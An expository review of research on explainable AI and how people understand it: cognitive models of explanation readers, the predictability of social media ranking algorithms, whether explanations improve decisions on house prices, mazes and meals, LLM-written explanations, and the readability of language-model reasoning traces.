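In earlier interviews, 24 students described how they used each format. Some who saw weights did rough arithmetic, while others ignored the numbers and relied on the sign of each weight and whether the attribute looked high or low. Those who saw the tree followed its branches. When asked to reverse an output, some students repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case.

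The cognitive model in this study, CoXAM, adds a choice between strategies. It gives each one a value:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected seconds

The parameter γ sets how heavily the model penalizes time. Reading an item takes one second in the model and a mental calculation takes two, so the model can favor a quick strategy even if it is slightly less accurate. CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy to within about 1.8 percentage points at forward simulation and about 5.5 at reversing outputs. It also estimated that people with rules had fallen back on an earlier change in about 43 percent of attempts to reverse an output, but nobody asked the 340 participants how they had decided. As with CoAX, the two measures of fit disagree in one case. For people who saw mushroom rules, a model that followed the tree with occasional random errors had a better BIC than CoXAM, 47.1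 against 52.5.

### Whether simulated readers could replace some user studies

The CoAX study paid about £3,000 in total to the 335 people who passed the screening. One such experiment is affordable, but repeating it for every design is expensive. A bank comparing five lengths of letter in three formats would need 15 groups of readers, while CoAX runs on a laptop. Engineers could use a model like CoAX to discard poor designs early, then test only the remaining few with people.

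The model can only make mistakes that have been built into it. Its strategies came from 20 students, and it would never have produced the error that Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists, who often mistook the scores on a SHAP chart for the AI system's predictions. It also assumes that the reader has seen a series of cases and learned the output of each. This describes a loan officer, but not an applicant who has received one letter and has no earlier cases to recall.

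Matching people's answers is also a weak test of whether a simulated reader reasons as they do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts with highlighting meant to mark the regions that determined a simulated AI's decision. Even when the highlighting was completely correct, only some participants predicted the decisions well, and some of those participants described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A simulated reader fitted to their predictions would appear to have understood the pattern, even though they had described it incorrectly.

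Bin Rawshan and colleagues similarly say that CoAX is for forming hypotheses and that "real user studies must still be conducted for conclusive claims". They want the strategies to come from interviews with the intended readers, because developers may not think the way those readers do. They also warn that a designer who optimizes for simulated accuracy may neglect readers' satisfaction, trust and ability to work out what would change an output.

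Other researchers have modelled readers of other displays. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) predicted how people would interpret heatmaps on photographs by assuming they compare each heatmap with the explanation they would have given. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's answers. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) simulated people using desktop software by combining a language model with separate modules for perception, memory and intentions. It reproduced recorded behaviour better than ordinary computer-use agents did, though the task did not involve understanding an AI. A language model on its own would be easier to set up than either. But in *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues object that such a model may imitate people's answers and give plausible reasons for them without anyone being able to trace how it reached those answers. They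 would use a language model only to supply background knowledge to a cognitive model.

A stricter test of CoAX would be to publish its predictions for nine attributes and then recruit people to read nine bars. If people did worse with nine bars than with five, designers would know not to rely on the model to decide how long an explanation should be, which is one of the things they would most like to use it for.

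## Predicting a social media feed from its behaviour

Unlike readers of feature scores, people who use a social media feed usually get no explanation. They see posts in some order and have to work out the ranking for themselves. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict even a very complicated algorithm if it ranks posts by an idea they already have, but may fail to predict a simple one that uses an unfamiliar idea.

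### Folk theories of feeds

Researchers call users' own explanations of how a feed works "folk theories". These are looser than mental models and can include beliefs about a company's motives. According to DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, users care more about whether a theory helps them reach their goals than whether anyone could prove it correct.

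Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, and 25 of them did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. They thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely, and participants often blamed friends for excluding them. Users now tend to know that an algorithm is involved. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) believed that feeds rely mainly on likes, replies and other engagement. Those who were dissatisfied suspected an agenda unrelated to their preferences.

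Such theories are hard to check from a single account. Many TikTok users believe that the company "shadow bans" political posts by secretly showing them to fewer people, and often cite a drop in their own numbers as proof. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, one side appeared to reach fewer people (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). But each reading depends heavily on the one before it, and when they compared whole accounts instead, the gap disappeared. Their data rule out moderate or large differences between the two sides, though not small ones or the demotion of individual posts. A creator who watches one account has far less data. Feeds also keep changing with few signs to users, so a theory that worked once may not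 work again (DeVito, 2021).

### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

Popowski and colleagues start from an older account of how people build a mental model. In that account, a person recognizes what the system responds to, combines those observations into one picture, and applies the picture to new cases. The researchers derive a condition on the algorithm from each stage, and theorize that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three.

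| Condition | Meaning | A feed that meets it | A feed that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes readily to mind | Most likes first | Most first-person pronouns first |
| Compact | The concept forms a single idea | Newest first | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | People who apply the concept get the same results as the algorithm | Newest first | Most likes first, but with some posts swapped at random |

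Each failing feed fails only the condition in its own row. People know what pronouns are and can count them, but hardly anyone thinks to do so when reading political posts. The formula in the second row uses only numbers that appear on every post. A post with 900 likes, 20 retweets and 10,000 views scores (900 − 400) / 10,000 = 0.05, while one with 300 likes, 5 retweets and 2,000 views scores (300 − 100) / 2,000 = 0.10. The less popular post therefore ranks higher, but no everyday word describes what it has more of.

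All three conditions depend on the reader and the setting. Sports would be an obvious concept in a general feed but not in one made up of political posts. Compactness depends on the chunks a person already has, so a ranking based on American hate speech law might be one chunk for a constitutional lawyer but a dozen for anyone else. People also disagree about what is funny, so a feed that ranks posts by humour could be aligned with one reader and not with another.

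### Guessing which post ranks higher

The researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people assigned to each algorithm. Participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with each post's text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. The feed started with six posts from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and participants could add more. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher. This is forward simulation, as in the study of feature scores, but without explanations.

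People chose correctly 85 percent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. Even the least predictable of the five algorithms that met all the conditions, at 79.6 percent, was easier to predict than any of the other 20, which reached at most 61.6 percent.

The paper's regression coefficients imply that the three conditions work together rather than separately. For feeds that met none, one or two of the conditions, a typical participant had between a 48 and a 58 percent chance of being right, with no steady rise as more conditions were met. For feeds that met all three, the chance was about 89 percent. The effects of single conditions and pairs would have predicted only about 57 percent, and the three-way interaction accounts for the rest of the increase. A designer who makes a feed's concept more familiar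 may therefore see no benefit if the concept still mixes several ideas.

The paper's coefficients give an odds ratio of about 9 between feeds that met all the conditions and feeds that met none. The paper reports this ratio as 6.2, which is only the part that comes from the interaction.

### Writing quality and commas

One of the predictable feeds ranked posts by writing quality, which GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, scored between 0 and 1. Nobody could follow the whole calculation behind a score, yet people predicted the ranking about 80 percent of the time or better. Another feed ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. This score is easy to calculate (a post with three commas and one full stop gets 0.75), but people predicted the ranking no more than about 60 percent of the time.

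The comma feed is computationally simple because it takes few steps to calculate, whereas the writing feed is cognitively simple because a person can reproduce most of its results with one familiar idea. Researchers often try to make models understandable by reducing computational complexity, for example by removing connections or shortening formulas. Popowski and colleagues argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a user to understand a model. They cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with convoluted inputs can be more opaque than a deep network. However, a person who can predict the writing feed has learned nothing about how GPT-4o arrives at a score. The circuits that Gao and colleagues drew do show a model's mechanism, but only to the few people who can read them.

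The two kinds of simplicity also call for different explanations. One sentence about commas would probably make the comma-based feed easy to predict, because its rule is easy to apply but doesn't readily come to mind. A one-sentence explanation of the formula with likes, retweets and views would help less, because the reader would still have to calculate. The experiment did not test either explanation.

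Unusually few people fully identified what the writing feed was doing, compared with the other four predictable feeds. Someone who always put the less toxic post first would have agreed with the feed on 85 percent of pairs, and someone who always put the more left-wing post first would have agreed on 71 percent. Some participants may therefore have predicted GPT-4o's judgement of writing from the posts' toxicity or politics, without considering the writing.

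### Right answers from wrong mental models

The same thing happened with other feeds. After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated each description from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). Participants whose descriptions matched completely were right 97.5 percent of the time on the test, compared with 55 percent for those whose descriptions did not match at all. But 8 percent of all participants scored at least 80 percent even though their descriptions matched weakly or not at all.

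They succeeded because of correlations in the posts. In the feed that ranked by likes, the posts near the top also had more replies, retweets and views, so a person who thought it ranked by any of these instead would have ordered every pair correctly. Other correlations were accidental. For the formula with likes, retweets and views, one participant put the shorter post first and was right 87 percent of the time. Two people predicted the pronoun feed almost perfectly by giving a lower rank to posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Like the network that detected raised cheeks from the mouth, they had learned a pattern that held only in the examples they saw.

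Such a mental model works until someone changes the posts. A person who thinks the writing feed punishes toxicity would wrongly expect it to rank a well-argued but abusive post low. To find out what people have understood, a researcher has to choose pairs of posts for which the right idea and the likely wrong ones lead to different predictions.

People without a good theory mostly relied on whatever was visible. Among those whose feed did not use engagement, 44 percent believed it did. More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after practice questions contradicted it, and those with several features rarely specified how the algorithm combined them. One thought the ranking "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. Such a vague theory is hard to disprove because some combination of its features would fit almost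 any result, but for the same reason it hardly helps anyone choose between two posts. Popowski and colleagues suggest that folk theories of real feeds persist for similar reasons.

The descriptions also show that people had trouble finding the right idea but rarely had trouble applying it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave descriptions that were a strong or complete match, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable feeds. The paper reports that these 125 were 61 percent of the people who saw those feeds, but with about 50 people per feed, the figure would be closer to half.

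### Is "aligned" another word for "predictable"?

Someone who realizes that a feed puts well-written posts first, and whose judgements of writing match the algorithm's, will by definition predict the feed correctly. The claim that the three conditions are sufficient is therefore nearly true by construction, and a defender of the theory could blame almost any failure on poor alignment. Random swaps have a related problem, because nobody can predict which posts the researchers swapped, however well they understand the rest of the ranking. The claim that people would find the concept on their own, from a short feed and ten practice questions, could more easily have turned out false.

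Researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring alignment separately. They could ask one group to rank posts by writing quality, measure how often its rankings agree with GPT-4o's, and use that rate to forecast how well a second group will predict the unexplained feed. The researchers suggest a measure of this kind in the paper's appendix, but for the experiment they classified all 25 algorithms themselves, by argument rather than measurement. Some of their arguments are debatable. For example, they considered writing quality available partly because good grammar and lengthy descriptions stand out, but they instructed GPT-4o to assess reasoning and clarity and to mark down excessive length.

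An earlier version of the study shows how much the classification matters. It included a feed that ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers had classed this feed as not compact, but people predicted it significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many participants had used other ideas that happened to correlate with the ranking. When the researchers ran a follow-up using posts without those correlations, accuracy fell. This supports their explanation, but they then dropped the feed from the main experiment, partly because they considered a combination of two features a grey area. Elsewhere they call Reddit's original ranking compact, although it also combines two features by subtracting downvotes from upvotes.

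In the main experiment, the five algorithms labelled as meeting all three conditions were also the five most predictable. The chance of this happening would be about 1 in 53,000 if the labels had nothing to do with predictability. But all five had already appeared in the earlier study, where people had predicted such feeds better than the rest, and the researchers expected people to fail on all 16 algorithms that were new to the main experiment. The experiment therefore gives broader support to the claim that failing a condition makes a feed hard to predict than to the claim that meeting all three makes it easy. To test the second claim, independent raters could classify new algorithms before anyone tries to predict their feeds.

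### Rare failures and the engineer who has to fix them

Every test question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. A real feed often chooses between posts that are ranked close together, where mistakes are more likely. A person can get a very good prediction score without foreseeing any of those mistakes. If an algorithm misjudges one post in 100, a person who assumes that it never does will be right 99 times out of 100.

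Popowski and colleagues accept that predicting errors requires more, often including knowledge of the algorithm's internals. In their example, "sorting by engagement, with inappropriate content down-ranked" is a good enough mental model for someone who browses for entertainment. But a person who writes about past self-harm to reach others in recovery needs to know exactly which content the algorithm down-ranks as inappropriate.

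Some failures have nothing to do with ranking. In January 2026, days after a mostly American group of investors took control of TikTok's US business, some videos showed zero views and some users could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that many people accused the new owners of censorship. The companies blamed a power cut at a data centre for the wider technical problems, and TikTok was still investigating the blocked messages. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) quotes TikTok's warning that creators might temporarily see "0" views. TikTok had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation. An engineer with access to the server logs could have told a broken counter from a suppressed video, but a user looking at the screen could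 not.

The experiment also left out personalized feeds and used few rankings that platforms use. X released the code for its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land, a model based on xAI's Grok ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement, and X has removed every hand-engineered feature. Popowski and colleagues think that users readily think of engagement but do not know how a platform weighs the parts of engagement. They suggest showing users a score or the weights, but acknowledge that platforms may refuse because posters could exploit the information.

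An engineer who learns that posts about recovery keep sinking would need more than the weights to find the fault. The description "It ranks by engagement" would not help locate it, because that is true both before and after the fault appears. The engineer has to find out whether a filter removed the posts before they reached the ranking model. If they did reach it, the engineer can check which prediction was too low, such as the chance of a reply, and whether the training data contained enough posts of this kind. Then the engineer can change one part, run the same posts again, and see whether they rise and whether abusive posts rise with them.

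## Whether explanations improve decisions about house prices, mazes and meals

Loan officers need to follow the bank's network when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, whereas the people who predicted feeds and wine classifications did not have to act on their predictions. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI system by giving them its advice on the price of an apartment, the way out of a maze or the nutrients in a meal.

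### Apartment prices with the formula in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Most participants had the help of a model. One version used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

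One version of the model predicted an apartment's price from two facts about it, and the other used those two and six more, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to a subway station. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction on ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

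In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. A fifth had no model. For twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

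People estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately with a model's help, but they would have done better still by copying its estimates. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the average errors from this research as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. No way of presenting the model led to clearly better estimates than the rest. In an unplanned analysis, estimates were worst when people could see the eight-feature formula.

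The test ended with two unusual apartments. The two-feature formula valued a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms at $1.19 million, although it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and a predicted price of about $1.5 million. People with a model priced both apartments too high compared with people who had none. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who saw only the prediction. The evidence is mixed for the two-bathroom apartment, because people who saw a formula made larger errors but did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

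The researchers could set this trap because they had read the formula and seen that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Developers can look for errors in a formula in the same way before anyone relies on the model, and they do not have to price an apartment at the same time.

### Why people overlooked the extra bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula had accurately guessed the model's prediction, which was too high, so their anchor was too high. Those who did not know the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. The other was information overload, because people busy with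 coefficients might not notice the layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This time, seeing a formula did not make them significantly worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

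Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.05 million has moved halfway from their own estimate to the model's, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not change significantly when the researchers labelled the hidden model a "human expert".

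The fourth experiment tested the overload account with 800 people, who no longer had to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red message beside the unusual apartments that pointed out the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's overestimates, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole cause. The message improved estimates, and the formula no longer made a significant difference among people who saw it.

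This result is consistent with information overload but does not establish it. The formula in the fourth experiment had only two features, well within the limits of working memory. Rather than overloading people, it may have drawn their attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms. The message would have corrected either problem. Whichever the cause, a designer could flag unusual inputs or ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model.

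### Reasons that make any advice more persuasive

People who had a model's help priced ordinary apartments better than people without it, but much of that improvement could have come from following a more accurate adviser. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem throughout earlier research on explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so the best procedure in such a case is to let the AI decide without the person.

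They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone with AI help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Participants could earn a bonus for high scores, which gave them a reason not to copy the AI.

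On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

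Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent even when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to ignore it. The researchers also tried arguing for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they knew the AI might be wrong but still did not know the right answer.

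### The price of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, and many do not. For example, reading an argument about an LSAT passage may take as much effort as working out the answer.

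Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, a correct answer earns 50 cents, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then adds 20 percent of 50 cents, or 10 cents, to the expected reward. At the basic pay in these studies, $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents is worth 30 seconds, so checking makes sense only if it takes less time than that. If a large maze takes 90 seconds to solve but ten seconds to check with the path marked, it is worth checking only when the path is marked. If a small maze takes five seconds either way, it is worth checking with or without the path. Written directions that take 80 seconds to follow would not make checking worthwhile.

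The researchers tested this argument with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80 percent of the time. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| Change | Size of maze | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Small | No clear change |
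| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Medium | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Large | Lower |
| Highlighted path in place of written directions ("left, up, right") | Medium and large | Lower |
| Path turns blue after it crosses a wall | Large | None, among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze in place of 1 cent | Large | Lower |

Written directions were no better than the AI's answer alone. The result for the blue path is striking, but it comes from a small exploratory study.

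In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one that also had an explanation for fewer credits. The number of credits on offer changed with each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The amounts are hard to interpret because the rule printed in the paper raises the offer after someone accepts it twice in a row. Someone who always chose the explanation would give up about 67 credits, not nearly all 100. People also gave up credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes, where the paths had not clearly reduced over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone. This suggests that the paths saved effort, but not that people used them to catch errors.

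Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighted paths to reduce over-reliance in medium mazes. When the highlighting did not, they suggested that the mazes were too easy. The theory would be harder to defend in this way if researchers timed people as they checked answers in one study and used those times to predict over-reliance in another.

A more serious limitation is that a maze path is evidence about the answer itself, since anyone who sees the path cross a wall knows that the exit is wrong. The feature scores for the bank's applicant are not evidence of this kind, because they add up to 0.48 whether or not she would have repaid the loan. They make checking easier only in special cases, such as a penalty for a missed payment that a loan officer can look up. *Justified or Just Convincing? (2026)* summarizes Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations seldom help people and AI do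 better together because they do not help anyone verify the answer.

### Designs that make people think first

A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call devices that do this cognitive forcing functions. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are meant to interrupt quick judgements. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and showed how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste.

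Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also accepted less of the correct advice. When the AI was wrong, its list left out the ingredient that mattered, so participants could in principle have noticed the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but few of those who were shown the advice from the start did.

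People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who trusted or liked their system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance.

Forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking made the best complete substitution 11 percent of the time with a forcing design and 2 percent of the time without one. Among other people, the rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became better at finding the ingredient to replace.

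### When predicting the AI favours the wrong explanation

Ratings can also mislead designers because people's preferences depend on the task researchers give them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared forward simulation with a real decision. In both experiments, people saw photographs of meals and two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One kind showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

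In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | Photographs 40%, ingredients 41% | Photographs 63%, ingredients 48% |

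A designer who tested only forward simulation would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the photographs. The decision-makers preferred the ingredients, so relying on their preference would have led the designer to choose the explanation that was worse at helping them catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

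They suggest that people predicting the AI must read its explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those in the second may have accepted the advice rather than work through them. The photographs may also have made errors easier to spot. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four similar meals it showed revealed the mistake.

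This experiment is more favourable to explanations than the one with beer reviews. People who saw the AI's advice with an explanation were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw the advice alone and 46 percent for those with no AI. But the advice came without a confidence level, so explanations were compared with a weaker alternative. The AI was also 75 percent accurate, so participants could have done just as well by always agreeing with it.

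Asking participants to think aloud can change how they behave. Of the eleven people who judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. The strategies in CoAX also came from people who were thinking aloud, so the model may describe people who read more carefully than a loan officer with forty files would.

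### The feeling of understanding

People who judge an explanation by how well they think they understand it may be wrong. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how a device worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People can easily mistake knowing what a device does, or being able to see its parts, for knowing how the parts produce the result.

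Explanations of AI can create the same illusion of understanding. In the experiment where people judged the fat in meals, those who saw explanations rated their understanding of the AI 3.84 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.67 from those who saw none. Ratings did not differ detectably between explanations using photographs and those using ingredients, even though people caught far more errors with the photographs. Nobody had to describe how the AI worked before giving a rating, so nothing would have exposed gaps in their knowledge. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues had people without technical training study a model through SHAP scores, then tested them on it. The participants' confidence in their understanding fell after the test.

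*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which even experts were greatly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to design. A designer's belief that an explanation is clear is therefore poor evidence that it is, and so is a reader's rating given before the reader has had to use the explanation.

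### How many papers test explanations on people

According to Suh and colleagues, very few researchers test AI explanations with people. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then searched these for phrases that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and found 253. Three people read each paper and removed 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of human evaluation, which is 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

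This figure is almost certainly too low. The researchers read only the papers that passed the second search, and counted all the others as having no human evaluation. The search terms did not include "user study". The abstract by Bansal and colleagues mentions "user studies" but none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed their experiment with 1,626 people. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) found 100 relevant articles for *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of user studies in a single area, though some of the systems in those articles did not use AI.

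Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7 percent. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and about one in five of those papers tested explanations with users. The true share probably depends on the field and what counts as a test, but even one in five is low for methods meant to help people understand.

The quality of the 128 evaluations is also a concern. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. The experiments with meals give good reason to doubt participants' ratings of explainability.

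### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used highlights, scores or short lists as explanations. A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of any answer, including a wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. The explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, as they had with reviews and LSAT questions.

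People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is easy to notice, as is a maze path that goes through a wall. Sources help people check an answer only if they read them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* notes that few people do.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)*, explanations written by a language model also made people rely more on the AI without improving average accuracy. Persuasive explanations made people take longer, but fewer of those who read them outperformed the AI, so the extra time evidently did not go into effective checking.

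The main opposing result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)*, which again used LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

| What people saw with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Its answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

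The language model's explanations helped people accept correct answers and recover from wrong ones. They were the only form of help that made people more accurate than the AI. People who saw only the answer accepted just 62.5 percent of the correct advice, so explanations could have helped by persuading more people to accept it. But persuasion alone cannot explain why people also recovered better from wrong answers. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the passage, which is impossible for a claim about an outside fact. The study was small, with about 80 or 90 participants across the four conditions, judging by its statistics.

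Designers could try to reproduce this benefit by having the model argue for and against an answer instead of recommending one. *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)* recommends testing such explanations and cites work in which they reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

More accurate models could make over-reliance harder to prevent. In the invented example with a 50-cent reward, if the AI is right 99 percent of the time, checking an answer gains a participant only half a cent on average, which is worth a second and a half of their time. Given those rewards, it would be sensible to accept every answer, but people who did so would miss every remaining error. An explanation could change their behaviour only if it made an error visible almost at a glance, or if the loss from a mistake were much greater than 50 cents, as it is for an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses.

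## Reasoning traces of language models and the people who read them

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace is often far longer than the answer. Training mostly rewards these models for correct answers, whether or not anyone can follow the trace, but readers can easily mistake it for an explanation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the traces most useful for training a model are also the clearest to people, and found that they were among the least clear.

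### Four versions of the same reasoning

The questions in the study concerned events that overlap in time. Each one came with a short list of dated facts about a person. For example, the facts might give a footballer's clubs and the years at each, and the question might ask where the player was while captain of the national team. Bhambri and colleagues prepared four kinds of trace for such questions:

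- **Raw traces**, the full text written by DeepSeek R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on questions it answered correctly.
- **Summaries** of the raw traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
- **After-the-fact explanations**, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the question, the raw trace and the answer.
- **Verified steps**, which a program assembled by picking the relevant facts out of the list.

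They then trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate each kind of trace followed by the correct answer. On 950 new questions, three of the four models were most accurate when trained on raw traces. All four were less accurate when trained on verified steps than on summaries or explanations.

A separate group of 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

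| | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Verified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
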